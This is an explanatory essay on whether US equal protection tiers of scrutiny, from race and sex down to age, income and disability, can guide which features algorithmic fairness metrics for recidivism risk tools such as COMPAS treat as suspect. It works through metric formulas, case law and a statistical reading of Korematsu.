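# US equal protection scrutiny as a guide to which features an algorithmic fairness metric should treat as suspect

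## The tests courts use and the places a feature enters a fairness metric

Equal protection scrutiny is the set of tests that US courts apply when a government treats people differently because of a trait such as race, sex or age. The tests are based on the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deny anyone "the equal protection of the laws". Courts read the Fifth Amendment to hold the federal government to the same duty. A government needs an extremely strong justification to treat people differently by race and a fairly strong one to do so by sex. For most other distinctions, including age, almost any sensible reason is enough.

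Algorithmic fairness is a field of computer science that studies whether predictive systems treat people fairly. These systems turn facts about a person into a score or a decision. Some of them, called risk assessment tools, predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss court, and judges consult their scores when deciding on bail, sentences and parole. The best known is COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts in Florida and many other states have used. It became notorious in 2016, when the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica reported racial bias in its scores.

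Researchers have since defined fairness in many ways, and most of these definitions require a list of the traits that matter. In *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025) proposed using the courts' ranking of traits as a source for that list when assessing tools like COMPAS. If the idea works, a designer or auditor could use the ranking to decide which features to keep out of a model, which to compare outcomes across, and which to disregard when judging whether two people are alike. But lawyers and computer scientists mean different things by treating a feature as suspect, so the terms each field uses need to be explained first.

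### The three tiers

Most laws classify people. A drinking age does so by age and a tax bracket by income, and no legislature could work if courts struck down every such classification. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025) restates the usual approach, in which courts uphold most classifications if they are rationally related to a legitimate end but look more closely at those based on a short list of traits. Lawyers call the levels of review tiers. The grouping of traits below mostly follows *Constitutional Equal Protection Analysis* (2026), a one-page chart from the Congressional Research Service, whose staff do legal research for Congress. "Alienage" means not being a citizen, and "fit" is how closely a classification matches its stated purpose.

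| Tier | Traits | Who must make the case | Purpose | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Race and color; usually national origin, alienage and ancestry | The government | Compelling | Narrowly tailored |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Sex; birth outside marriage | The government | Important | Substantially related |
| Rational basis review | Age, disability, income, veteran status and nearly everything else | The challenger | Legitimate | Rationally related |

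The tests differ more in practice than their adjectives suggest. Under rational basis review, a person challenging a law must refute every conceivable reason for it, whether or not the legislature actually had that reason in mind. The Court wrote in a 1993 case, quoted in the law-review article *Successful Rational Basis Claims* (1999), that challengers must "negative every conceivable basis which might support it". In *Skrmetti*, Tennessee had barred doctors from giving minors puberty blockers and hormones to treat gender dysphoria. The majority held that the law drew its lines by age and medical use, found plausible reasons for both, and upheld the law without further inquiry. Governments do sometimes lose even under this test. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), in which a city's ban on group homes for people with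 disabilities failed because it rested on prejudice.

Intermediate scrutiny, which the Court first applied to sex in *Craig v. Boren* (1976), moves the burden of justification to the government. In *United States v. Virginia* (1996), the Court wrote that this burden "rests entirely on the State" (excerpted by the National Constitution Center). It also required the state's reason to be its real one, not one "invented post hoc in response to litigation" (from the longer extract in Open Casebook). A court can therefore uphold an age rule, but not a sex rule, for a reason that the state's lawyers thought up after the lawsuit began.

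The fit need not be perfect, however. In *West Virginia v. B. P. J.* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld state laws limiting girls' and women's sports teams to "biological females". The Court judged the sex-based line by how well it fits the general problem it addresses, not by its effect on one person. A state may keep a line that suits most of a class but not all of it. But the Court acknowledged that if the state's reasons fail for an especially large subclass, that may show the fit is too loose.

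A distinction that triggers strict scrutiny is called a "suspect classification", a term that goes back to *Korematsu v. United States* (1944). It is suspect whichever group it burdens. Lawyers call sex "quasi-suspect". Under strict scrutiny, the government must show a compelling interest and means narrowly tailored to it, which *B. P. J.* describes as requiring "a much tighter relationship" between the distinction and its purpose. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, a case about race in drawing voting districts, the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) counted only two purposes that its precedents had accepted as justifying government use of race: avoiding imminent and serious danger in prisons, such as a race riot, and remedying specific, identified discrimination that violated the Constitution or a statute.

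In law, the government can use a suspect classification if it meets a heavy burden of justification, though a designer may wrongly read "suspect" as "banned." The level of scrutiny also varies or remains unsettled for some features. The Supreme Court reviews federal rules about noncitizens more leniently than state rules, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, and it has let states reserve jobs such as police officer, teacher and probation officer for citizens. It has never treated race that way. Appeals courts disagree about which tier covers transgender status, and the Congressional Research Service reports that the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

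### What a fairness metric computes

A fairness metric measures how far a system's treatment of people departs from some definition of fairness. Let $Y$ be whether the defendant reoffended (1 if so, 0 if not), $S$ the tool's score, read as a probability, and $\hat{Y}$ the decision based on the score (1 for a high-risk flag). Let $A$ be the grouping feature, which the metric uses to sort people and compare their outcomes, and let $a$ and $b$ be two of its values.

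Group fairness means equality of some statistic across the groups. When the statistic is simply the share of people whom the tool flags, the requirement is demographic parity:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$$

Demographic parity takes no account of who went on to reoffend. Metrics of error do. Equal true positive rates require the tool to catch the same share of actual reoffenders in each group, and equal false positive rates require it to flag wrongly the same share of people who stayed out of trouble. One formula covers both, with $y=1$ for the true positives and $y=0$ for the false ones:

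$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=b)$$

Calibration runs in the other direction, from the score to the outcome. A score should mean the same thing whoever receives it, so that of the people in any group who score 0.6, 60 percent go on to reoffend:

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=a) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=b) = s$$

In general, a tool cannot satisfy all of these criteria, though each sounds like something a fair tool ought to satisfy. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group, of whom 400 in group $a$ and 300 in group $b$ will reoffend. The tool gives everyone a score of either 0.6 or 0.2 and flags those with 0.6. It gives the higher score to 500 people in group $a$ and 250 in group $b$, and in both groups exactly 60 percent of the high scorers and 20 percent of the low scorers reoffend. The tool is perfectly calibrated, yet it flags half of group $a$ and a quarter of group $b$.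 It flags 300 of the 400 reoffenders in group $a$ (75 percent) and 150 of the 300 in group $b$ (50 percent). Among people who never reoffend, it wrongly flags 200 of 600 in group $a$ (33 percent) and 100 of 700 in group $b$ (14 percent).

These numbers are invented, but the same conflict arises for any imperfect tool when groups reoffend at different rates. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that such a tool's flags cannot be equally reliable in every group if both of its error rates are also equal across groups. An auditor who has chosen race as the grouping feature therefore still has to choose which statistic to equalize, and cannot derive that choice from the tiers of scrutiny.

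Individual fairness does away with groups and compares people in pairs. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues gave it a formal definition in 2012, and Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Effort-aware Fairness*, build on it. For every pair of people $x$ and $x'$, the definition requires

$$D(M(x), M(x')) \le d(x, x')$$

Here $M(x)$ is the result that the system gives to person $x$, $D$ is the distance between two results, and $d$ is the distance between two people. If $d$ puts two defendants 0.1 apart, their risk scores may differ by at most 0.1. The rule that computes $d$ is the similarity function, and the whole definition hangs on it. One simple version is a weighted distance over the features:

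$$d(x,x') = \sqrt{w_1(\text{difference in prior arrests})^2 + w_2(\text{difference in age})^2 + \dots}$$

Ignoring a feature means giving it a weight of zero. This makes the requirement stricter, because the distance $d$ between two people shrinks when there is less to tell them apart, and their scores must then be closer together. Someone has to choose the weights, and Nguyen and colleagues concede that the field has found it hard to define a distance that works across applications. They propose adding a term for how much effort a person has made to change, so that two people with the same arrest total but different histories no longer count as identical.

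### One defendant, three features

"Treat this feature as suspect" can now mean any of three instructions:

- Do not let the model use it as an input, that is, as one of the features from which it produces a score.
- Use it as a grouping feature, and require outcomes to match across it.
- Give it no weight in the similarity function.

One kind of instruction does not imply the others. A tool can leave race out of its inputs and still produce very different outcomes by race, because other inputs carry information about race. ZIP code is the standard example of such a proxy. An auditor who wants to compare outcomes by race needs race in the data, even if the model never uses it.

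The similarity function $d$ limits how a tool can use its inputs. If $d$ gives race no weight, two defendants who differ only in race are at distance zero, so a tool that met the inequality exactly would have to give them the same score. Race could be an input, but changing it alone would never change the score. Leaving race out of the inputs does not ensure that a tool satisfies the inequality, because the tool may still give two people very different scores based on their ZIP codes when $d$ treats them as nearly the same.

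Consider, then, a Black woman of 20 who faces a shoplifting charge and has one earlier arrest.

A defendant's race is the easy feature, at least as an input. COMPAS does not use race, and Nguyen and colleagues, who searched constitutions, cases, statutes and regulations, found a consensus against using it. The law can still require comparisons by race. California's Penal Code, for example, requires validation figures for pretrial tools that break down risk levels and predictive accuracy by race or ethnicity. Requiring a gap to be reported does not require closing it, however, and people have argued since 2016 over whether COMPAS should have to achieve racial parity. Race could also enter a metric through its measure of how similar two defendants are. Nguyen and colleagues offer a thought experiment in which someone wants equal outcomes across races but still considers two defendants of the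 same race more alike, other things equal, than two of different races. This shows that whether outcomes should be equal across races is a separate question from whether race should count toward similarity.

The legal sources split on whether a tool should use a defendant's sex as an input. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court approved of COMPAS using it, on the ground that this "promotes accuracy" to the benefit of defendants among others. If women reoffend less often than men with the same record, a tool that leaves out sex will rate a woman as riskier than she is. A Pennsylvania regulation also supports sex and age as inputs, while comparable regulations in Illinois and Oregon list neither. California asks for risk levels and accuracy by gender, as it does by race. A state could consistently let a tool use sex and also check how the tool's results differ between women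 and men.

Legal sources also differ on age. New York requires anyone assessing a sex offender's risk of reoffending to consider the offender's age at the first sex offense. Against this, Nguyen and colleagues cite *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), in which a federal court in New York let an expert inspect COMPAS data to help plaintiffs who said the tool punished juvenile offenders for their youth. They read the ruling as an implicit stance against using age. That reading seems too strong, because letting a party inspect evidence doesn't decide what the evidence proves. The breakdowns that Nguyen and colleagues quote from the California code also omit age, which makes some sense. If 20-year-olds reoffend more often than 60-year-olds, equal flag rates across ages would erase a difference the tool is meant to detect.

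Statutes do not always make clear whether they restrict a tool's inputs or its outcomes across groups. A New Jersey statute requires that pretrial release recommendations to judges not be "discriminatory based on race, ethnicity, gender, or socio-economic status". An Illinois statute requires the state's tool to "not discriminate on the basis of race, gender" and several other traits. Nguyen and colleagues read the New Jersey wording as a rule about inputs and the Illinois wording as a rule about group outcomes, but the wording is so similar that it is hard to see what justifies the different readings. A vendor selling one tool in both states could reasonably wonder whether to delete the gender field or to keep it and equalize the results.

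Ordinary people, too, give different answers about the same feature depending on where it is used. Nguyen and colleagues describe an experiment in which laypeople judged how similar pairs of defendants were. The experimenters tested whether showing a person's race, sex or age made participants more willing to accept opposite risk scores for similar defendants as fair. They concluded that a similarity function should include sex and age but ignore race. Yet when surveyed, most participants wanted all three kept out of the model's inputs. On this evidence, age may be used to decide which defendants are similar but not to calculate their scores. The first finding was inferred from how people judged cases and the second from what they said they preferred, so the gap could partly reflect the method.

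### Where the list of traits comes from

The formulas above work for any choice of $A$, even birth month or shoe size. *Effort-aware Fairness*, by Nguyen and colleagues, defines its grouping variable as "a protected demographic feature" and gives race, sex and age group as examples. This is ordinary practice in the field, but courts apply a different tier of scrutiny to each of these three traits.

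Courts have had to decide which differences between people count, a question the fairness formulas leave open. As early as 1920 the Supreme Court described the Equal Protection Clause as a command that "all persons similarly situated should be treated alike". This is very nearly the definition of individual fairness, and it also doesn't specify which differences matter. The courts answered with the tiers of scrutiny, which rank traits instead of just listing them and come with reasons that a designer can examine and reject. In *Skrmetti*, for instance, the Court says it distrusts sex-based lines because they too often reflect stereotypes or overbroad generalizations about men and women. A court may also one day apply these tests to a risk assessment tool, because equal protection limits governments, not private companies, and governments are the main users of such tools. Nguyen and colleagues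 hope that the ranking will help auditors with limited time decide which checks to run for which traits.

The tiers are hard to apply to a metric mainly because a tier measures how much justification a government needs for a distinction, while a designer has to decide where in the system a feature may appear. Using a feature as a model input comes closest to what courts review, because a tool that takes race as an input treats people differently by race fairly literally. Recording race only to compare outcomes looks more like a census, and the Congressional Research Service says a government may report race and sex in census data without equal protection review. The similarity function has no obvious courtroom counterpart except the phrase "similarly situated", which judges interpret case by case. In *B. P. J.* the Court repeated an older statement that the sexes "are not similarly situated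 in certain circumstances", and sports was one of them. Neither that phrase nor the tier for sex can settle whether a bail hearing is another.

Traits that no court has ranked fall into the bottom tier by default, alongside income and veteran status. A designer who copied the ranking mechanically would treat all of these traits as harmless. California does not treat income that way, since its code calls for disclosure of any disparate effect of a pretrial tool by income level. To judge whether a new feature belongs in the bottom tier, a designer needs to know why courts placed race and sex higher.

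## What makes a trait suspect

Judges, rather than legislatures, developed the list of suspect traits case by case, starting from a footnote in *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938). In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on shipping skimmed milk blended with cheaper fats. Courts normally leave economic laws like this alone, on the theory that voters will eventually correct the foolish ones. But the decision's fourth footnote suggested that "prejudice against discrete and insular minorities" might stop the political process from protecting them, and that judges might then need to examine laws more closely. A small, isolated group that most voters dislike can't rely on elections to correct laws that harm it.

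Later decisions turned the footnote into a loose test. *Deconstructing Justice Barrett's Skrmetti Concurrence on Transgender Rights*, a law review article about the latest dispute, counts four criteria:

- The group has a history of suffering deliberate discrimination.
- Its members share a trait that is immutable (they cannot change it) or highly visible.
- The group lacks political power.
- The trait usually has nothing to do with a person's ability to contribute to society.

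The U.S. Supreme Court has never fixed how many of these criteria a group must meet. Justice Samuel Alito surveyed the precedents in a separate opinion in *Skrmetti* and concluded that no single criterion is enough, and that the groups that succeeded made a strong showing on several.

### Traits the Court accepted

Race easily meets all four criteria. Alito recounts how states segregated trains, schools and parks by law, and used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. Race would probably be on the list even without the criteria, because the main purpose of the Fourteenth Amendment was to end official racial discrimination. Alito says national origin and ancestry joined the list largely because they are so close to race.

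In *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973), the military gave married servicemen benefits for their wives automatically, but made servicewomen prove that their husbands depended on them. Four justices wanted to scrutinize sex classifications as strictly as racial ones. They pointed to a long history of discrimination and to how visible sex is. They also called sex an "accident of birth" and argued that legal burdens should bear some relation to what a person is responsible for. They added that sex, unlike intelligence or physical disability, "frequently bears no relation to ability to perform or contribute to society".

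The four votes fell short of a majority, and three years later the Court settled on intermediate scrutiny instead. Alito explains this choice by saying that sex shares race's history and visibility, but that physical differences between men and women sometimes justify a distinction. Birth outside marriage also receives intermediate scrutiny. In *Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center, Inc.* (1985), the Supreme Court explained that children cannot control this status and that it has no bearing on what they can contribute.

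### Traits the Court refused

Two months before *Frontiero*, the Court rejected a claim about wealth in *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez* (1973). Texas funded its schools partly from local property taxes, so districts with cheap property had less to spend on each child. The Court said that a suspect class is one whose disabilities, history of unequal treatment or powerlessness call for "extraordinary protection from the majoritarian political process". It called the Texas families a "large, diverse, and amorphous class". They had in common only that they lived in districts with less taxable wealth, and some of them were well off. Justices now cite *Rodriguez* for the rule that poverty is not suspect, and later decisions said so outright, but its reasoning is at least as much about districts as about poor people.

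The Supreme Court considered age next, in *Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia* (1976). Massachusetts made uniformed state police officers retire at 50, and it retired Robert Murgia four months after he passed his annual physical examination. The Court acknowledged some discrimination against older people but found no "history of purposeful unequal treatment" like that based on race, and no special burdens imposed because of stereotypes that misjudged their abilities. Most people also reach old age, so the majority has some reason to treat the old decently. The retirement rule passed the lenient test because physical ability generally declines with age, even though the state could have relied on individual examinations.

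Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented in *Murgia* because the state already tested each officer every year and accepted that the tests worked, so he saw no reason to dismiss officers who kept passing them. A designer who gives a model someone's age faces much the same choice as the state, because age often substitutes an easily obtained group average for a direct measurement.

Intellectual disability was the closest case of the three. A company wanted to open a group home for 13 people in Cleburne, Texas, and the city refused it a permit that nursing homes and fraternity houses did not need. An appeals court put intellectual disability in the middle tier because people with it had suffered a history of "unfair and often grotesque mistreatment", lacked political power and could not change their condition. The Supreme Court disagreed. It said that the disability reduces people's abilities, to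 widely varying degrees, so lawmakers often have good reason to take it into account. It also said that laws funding special education and banning discrimination showed that legislators were not hostile and that people with intellectual disabilities could get their attention. The Court worried that it would then be hard to refuse similar claims from the aging, the mentally ill and the infirm. It still struck down the permit requirement under the lenient test.

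Bornstein reports in *Contextualizing Cleburne* that most legal experts criticized the decision as "aberrant and unsound". Its argument that protective laws weigh against closer review is hard to square with *Frontiero*, where four justices treated Congress's existing ban on sex discrimination in employment as a reason for closer review.

The most useful part of *Cleburne* for a designer is its explanation of why race is different. The Court wrote that race, alienage and national origin are "so seldom relevant to the achievement of any legitimate state interest" that laws based on them probably reflect prejudice. It told judges to ask whether government action based on a trait is likely to be valid "as a general matter". On this view, a tier of scrutiny works like a prior probability. A judge should start out suspicious of a law that sorts people by race if nearly every earlier one rested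 on prejudice, and should initially presume that a law mentioning intellectual disability is valid if most such laws provide schooling and services.

Designers are in a different position because they have one decision to consider and usually some data about it. They can check whether a disability matters to appearing in court, for example, without first guessing how often disability matters to government in general. The Court made this kind of check in the second half of *Cleburne*, when it found that the residents' disability gave the city no reason to treat their home differently from a boarding house.

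Some justices would have abandoned the fixed tiers. Marshall wanted courts to weigh the nature of the classification, the importance of what people lose and the strength of the state's interest on a single sliding scale. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in *Cleburne* that the cases already formed a "continuum of judgmental responses" and did not fit three separate standards. A sliding scale would suit a metric rather well, since weights in a similarity function can take any value, but it would give a designer no ranking of traits to copy.

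### A protected group or a distrusted distinction

"Suspect class" and "suspect classification" can lead to different metrics, although lawyers use the phrases almost interchangeably. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, for example, says in a footnote to her *Skrmetti* opinion that she will use either phrase for anything above rational basis review. A suspect class is a group that needs protection, such as Black people or women. A suspect classification is a distinction, such as race or sex, that courts distrust whichever group it burdens.

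Suppose an auditor compares false positive rates (FPR) across two groups. If the auditor's concern is to protect group $a$, the test has one side:

$$\text{FPR}_a - \text{FPR}_b \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap the auditor will tolerate. If the concern is the distinction itself, the test has two sides:

$$|\text{FPR}_a - \text{FPR}_b| \le \varepsilon$$

In the earlier invented example, the tool wrongly flagged 33 percent of group $a$ and 14 percent of group $b$. With a tolerance of 5 points, it fails both tests. If $b$ is instead the group that needs protection, the tool still fails the two-sided test but passes the one-sided test, because it wrongly flags a smaller share of $b$ than of $a$. The standard formulas for group fairness require equality in both directions, so a designer who uses them has sided with "classification", perhaps without noticing.

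Courts apply the same scrutiny whichever race or sex a law burdens. Barrett quotes an earlier opinion saying that the Equal Protection Clause covers "all ethnic groups seeking protection from official discrimination", and the drinking-age law in *Craig v. Boren* burdened young men. But the criteria for suspect traits fit this result badly. Everyone has a race and a sex, and a trait that is immutable or irrelevant for one person is usually so for another, but a history of oppression and a lack of power belong to particular groups. That history and lack of power explain why courts began to worry about race and sex, but not why a law that burdens white people or men should receive the same scrutiny.

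Two arguments support the two-sided rule. If race is almost never a good reason for a decision, that is true whichever group loses out. The rule also spares judges from ranking groups by how much they have suffered. *Skrmetti's Mistake*, an article on the website of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, goes further and argues that choosing at the outset which groups to protect more itself violates equal protection. A court that distrusts all racial distinctions equally avoids part of that objection, but it still has to decide that race deserves more distrust than age.

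Disability is the clearest case for a one-sided rule, which counts a tool as unfair only when it disadvantages the group. The *Cleburne* majority worried that closer scrutiny might discourage legislatures from helping disabled people at all, since helping them also means treating them differently. A two-sided test would count a tool that was slightly too generous to disabled applicants as just as unfair as one that was slightly too harsh.

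### The dispute over transgender status

The Supreme Court has not accepted a new suspect class in more than four decades, and transgender status is the current candidate. The majority in *Skrmetti* avoided the question by holding that Tennessee's law classified patients by age and medical use, though individual justices did address it. *Skrmetti Beyond Scrutiny*, a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, criticizes the majority for giving little guidance on how the Constitution applies to transgender people.

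Barrett, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, argued that transgender status fails the test because it is not "definitively ascertainable at the moment of birth" and some people later detransition (return to identifying with their biological sex). She also found the group too varied to be discrete, because "transgender" covers many different identities. She added that closer scrutiny would have judges supervising policy on medicine, restrooms and sports. Her most original argument was that a group's history of discrimination should count only if the discrimination was in the law, since the Fourteenth Amendment restrains governments and private prejudice is weak evidence that officials will discriminate too. She left open whether transgender people had suffered enough legal discrimination, because the parties had barely argued the point.

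Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent disputes nearly all of this. She wrote that American cities began making it a crime in 1843 to appear in public in the clothing of the other sex, and that the federal government had just begun expelling transgender service members from the military. She saw no connection between being transgender and the ability to contribute to society. She also noted that most races and ethnic groups are just as varied, and not all of their members are easy to identify by sight.

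A year later, in *B. P. J.*, the Supreme Court (2026) again declined to choose a tier, saying that the sports laws would survive either test. Designers therefore still have no national legal answer on whether transgender status is suspect. JURIST's *Supreme Court upholds West Virginia, Idaho bans on transgender athletes* (2026) reports that Thomas wrote separately to call gender dysphoria "a mutable mental state", unlike race, sex or national origin. Three other justices maintain that transgender status is quasi-suspect. In 2025, Alito counted two appeals courts that had treated it as at least quasi-suspect, one that had declined to, and one that had expressed "grave doubt".

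Much of the disagreement is about immutability, which scholars have criticized as both too narrow and too broad. *Deconstructing Justice Barrett's Skrmetti Concurrence on Transgender Rights* argues that it is too narrow. Courts look closely at distinctions based on religion, citizenship, and whether a child's parents were married at the birth, even though people can convert, noncitizens can naturalize, and parents can marry later. Even race has not always been obvious at birth. Homer Plessy, who lost the 1896 case that approved segregated trains, had African ancestry that other people could not see. The article favors a definition of immutability from *Watkins v. U.S. Army*, a 1980s case about a gay soldier, in which Judge William Norris asked whether a trait is so central to identity that it would be "abhorrent" to penalize a person for refusing to change it.

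The article also cites a survey in which 82.5 percent of people who had detransitioned gave at least one outside reason, such as family pressure, and only 2.4 percent put it down to doubt about their gender. Those figures are limited because the survey covered only people who identified as transgender when they answered it, so it missed anyone who had permanently stopped identifying that way.

The complaint that immutability is too broad comes from the constitutional scholar John Hart Ely, whom the Court quoted in *Cleburne*. People cannot change a physical disability or their intelligence, he noted, yet hardly anyone objects to all laws that take these traits into account. Defenders of the criterion explain that such traits are often relevant, but they are then relying on relevance instead of immutability, which Ely thought left little of the immutability theory.

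The best reply is that immutability was never meant to be the only test. Under the wording that Barrett and Alito both quote, a group must share "obvious, immutable, or distinguishing characteristics", so the shared trait need not be immutable. Immutability helps explain why a burden is unfair once the trait looks irrelevant, because the person did nothing to deserve the burden and can do nothing to escape it. Risk assessment tools show that responsibility matters more here than whether a trait can be changed. Nobody can change their past convictions, so a criminal record is as immutable as a birthplace. Yet few people would call it suspect, since they hold offenders responsible for their crimes. Arrests are more doubtful because they also depend on police decisions. Norris's definition loses some of this reasoning. Burdens imposed on people born outside marriage are a good example of undeserved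 burdens, but not many people would call the circumstances of their birth central to who they are.

Political powerlessness is also a flawed criterion. Women had been voting for half a century by the time of *Frontiero* and made up about half the electorate. The *Cleburne* majority remarked that any minority can say it lacks direct control over a legislature. Bruce Ackerman made a deeper objection in *Beyond Carolene Products* (1985). He argued that the footnote may be wrong about which minorities lack political power, because people who can recognize one another and live close together find it comparatively easy to organize, while members of scattered and anonymous groups may never find each other.

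Barrett would make the criterion stricter. Lower courts have tried to measure political power by looking at a group's seats in government or its support from medical associations and big law firms, which she dismisses as "sociological intuitions". She would look for past laws that discriminated against the group, and she reads powerlessness in *Carolene Products* as the lack of a vote. Judges could apply her test more consistently, since old statutes are easier to find than political influence is to measure. But the law review article calls her definition of powerlessness a radical departure that could endanger the protection of groups already on the list. Women, for example, could already vote in 1973, so they would not have counted as powerless under her definition. Her test also depends on past discrimination, so a group that is new, or that governments have only just begun to single out,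 would not qualify until it had a long enough history of discrimination in law.

### One trait in two tiers

Alienage shows that a designer can learn little from a trait's place in the ranking without knowing which government is acting and why. In *Graham v. Richardson* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down state rules that denied welfare benefits to some noncitizens living in the country lawfully, calling noncitizens a "prime example" of a discrete and insular minority. They cannot vote, so the footnote's logic fits them better than almost any other group.

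Yet when Congress limited noncitizens' access to Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, the Court applied a lenient test and upheld the limit in *Mathews v. Diaz* (1976). Barrett and Alito both explain the difference by the federal government's authority over immigration. A state that burdens lawful immigrants also intrudes on that authority, and Alito concludes that this intrusion matters more here than any history of discrimination. On that account, strict scrutiny of alienage is partly a rule about which government may draw such distinctions, so it would offer little guidance on whether citizenship is a fair basis for a decision.

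The exception that lets states reserve certain jobs for citizens covers only work close to self-government. The Court reasoned that a political community may choose its own members to exercise its power over people. It applied the exception to state troopers in *Foley v. Connelie* (1978) and, a year later, to public school teachers, because schools prepare children for citizenship. In *Bernal v. Fainter* (1984), it found that notaries fell outside the exception because certifying signatures was mostly clerical work, so it applied strict scrutiny and struck down Texas's citizenship requirement for them.

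Suppose a company sells one screening system to a state welfare office, a federal benefits agency and a state police academy. Citizenship is a suspect input for the welfare office but an ordinary one for the other two. A fairness metric copied from the chart of scrutiny tiers would wrongly treat it as suspect for all three.

### Five features against the criteria

The table applies the criteria to features that a predictive system might use, and the last column gives the tier of scrutiny. Several entries in the other columns are judgment calls, and the entire last row is an inference, because the Court has never ruled on a group defined by an algorithm.

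| Feature | History of discrimination | Immutable or visible | Politically powerless | Irrelevant to ability | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Some, mainly in employment | Visible, but changes for everyone | No, for older people | Often relevant | Rational basis |
| Disability | Long and severe | Often both | The Court said no | Depends on the task | Rational basis |
| Income | Yes, some of it in law | Neither | Arguable | Depends on the task | Rational basis |
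| ZIP code | Mostly through who lives there | Neither, though moving is costly | Varies by area | Usually irrelevant | Rational basis |
| Algorithm-made group | None | Invisible, and hard to escape | Members cannot organize | Unknown | Rational basis, by default |

The doctrine is clearest on age, at least for older people, whom *Murgia* held are not a suspect class. But risk assessment tools mostly count against the young. People under 18 cannot vote, and *Murgia* was not about them. The argument that everyone passes through each age is also weaker here, because the effects even out only if people face the same decision at every stage of life. A man whom a judge jails at 20, partly because of his age, benefits from a lower risk score at 60 only if he is arrested again.

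The criteria conflict for disability, so the result depends on how much weight relevance gets, and the Court gave it nearly all the weight. The Court treated a trait as relevant if it bears on what a person can do or on some legitimate aim. This differs from whether the trait improves a model's predictions. Race may well improve them when police arrest some groups more than others, and if that made it relevant, race would stop being suspect whenever the data showed a racial gap. A designer therefore has to judge whether there is a good reason to use a trait, which accuracy figures don't measure.

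Income has a stronger claim to be suspect than its tier suggests. States once limited voting to property owners, and some charged a poll tax until the 1960s, so poor people can point to both discrimination in law and loss of the vote, the two things Barrett looks for. Their claim is weaker because incomes change and the poor are a large and varied group. Those are sensible reasons for a court not to review every tax and fee in the country, but much weaker reasons for an auditor not to compare a bail tool's errors for rich and poor defendants, which takes only an income figure and a cutoff.

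Grouping people by ZIP code resembles *Rodriguez*, where the families shared little except where they lived. ZIP code by itself is not suspect under any of the criteria. People worry about it mainly as a proxy for race, but the criteria were made to judge one trait at a time and include no check for what else that trait reveals.

The criteria fail most completely in the last row. Machine learning systems can sort people into groups that have no name, such as those who scroll quickly, use a certain web browser and shop late at night. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter found in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) that discrimination law mostly does not cover such groups. They have no history, because nobody knew they existed. Their members don't recognize one another, so they are an extreme version of the anonymous groups that worried Ackerman. A US court would probably ask only whether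 a government had a rational basis for using the group, and a correlation with the outcome might well be enough.

Wachter argues that these groups still deserve protection because membership works like an immutable trait for the people in them. The grouping may be opaque or vague, shift as the model updates, or not match any concept people use to understand themselves. A woman who doesn't know that her browser lowered her score cannot respond by changing browsers. This immutability is "artificial" because the system's design creates it, so a designer could remove much of it by using features that people can see, understand and influence.

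This adds to the courts' criteria, but a designer who applied it strictly would have to give up many features that improve accuracy. People who know exactly which features count can also game them. It does not help much with grouping features, because an auditor cannot compare outcomes across a group that nobody has identified yet.

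## Race and strict scrutiny

The modern test for racial classifications began with *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), in which the U.S. Supreme Court majority wrote that legal restrictions on a single racial group are "immediately suspect" and that courts must give them "the most rigid scrutiny". The majority still upheld a wartime military order that forced everyone of Japanese ancestry out of part of the West Coast. The order was a very crude predictive system. The army wanted to find people who would spy for Japan or sabotage defense sites, but it could not know in advance who they were, so it used ancestry as a predictor.

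### Ancestry as a predictor of disloyalty

Let $A=1$ for residents of Japanese ancestry, $Y=1$ for disloyal people and $\hat{Y}=1$ for the people the army removed. The army's rule was simply $\hat{Y}=A$. Within the group, it caught every disloyal person and also removed every loyal one, so the true positive rate and the false positive rate were both 100 percent. The share of removals that were correct was therefore just the rate of disloyalty in the group:

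$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1) = P(Y=1 \mid A=1)$$

Nobody had measured that rate. The majority accepted the military's judgment that some Japanese Americans were disloyal, but said it had no doubt that most were loyal. It added that about 5,000 American citizens of Japanese ancestry had since refused to swear unqualified allegiance to the United States. The army removed about 70,000 citizens, so even if every refusal meant real danger, about 13 of every 14 were false positives. The refusals were also poor evidence of danger, because declining an oath is not espionage and investigators collected the answers after the army had forced people from their homes, which could well have changed how they answered.

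Fred Korematsu was one of the false positives. He was a citizen born in California, and nobody questioned his loyalty, but a federal court convicted him of staying in his home town of San Leandro. The majority said it was judging only his exclusion from the area. Justice Owen Roberts, in dissent, used the dates of the orders to show why that was unrealistic. An order from March 1942 forbade Korematsu to leave the zone, and an order from May forbade him to remain in it. His only lawful option was to report to an "assembly center", which Roberts called a euphemism for a prison. A false positive therefore led to detention, not just exclusion. An auditor can make the same mistake as the majority by treating a high-risk flag as only a label when judges routinely jail the people who receive it.

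The majority's main argument was that the military could not separate the disloyal from the loyal quickly enough in an emergency. Justice Frank Murphy replied that nearly four months passed between Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor and the first exclusion order, and almost eleven before the army removed the last person. He also noted that Britain had set up 112 tribunals early in the war, which examined about 74,000 German and Austrian residents in six months. They freed about 64,000 from all special restrictions and interned only 2,000. At that pace, hearings for all 112,000 people of Japanese ancestry on the coast would have taken about nine months, less time than the removals took. Britain's tribunals may have made mistakes, and a saboteur could have struck while waiting for a hearing, but the wait for removal also carried that risk.

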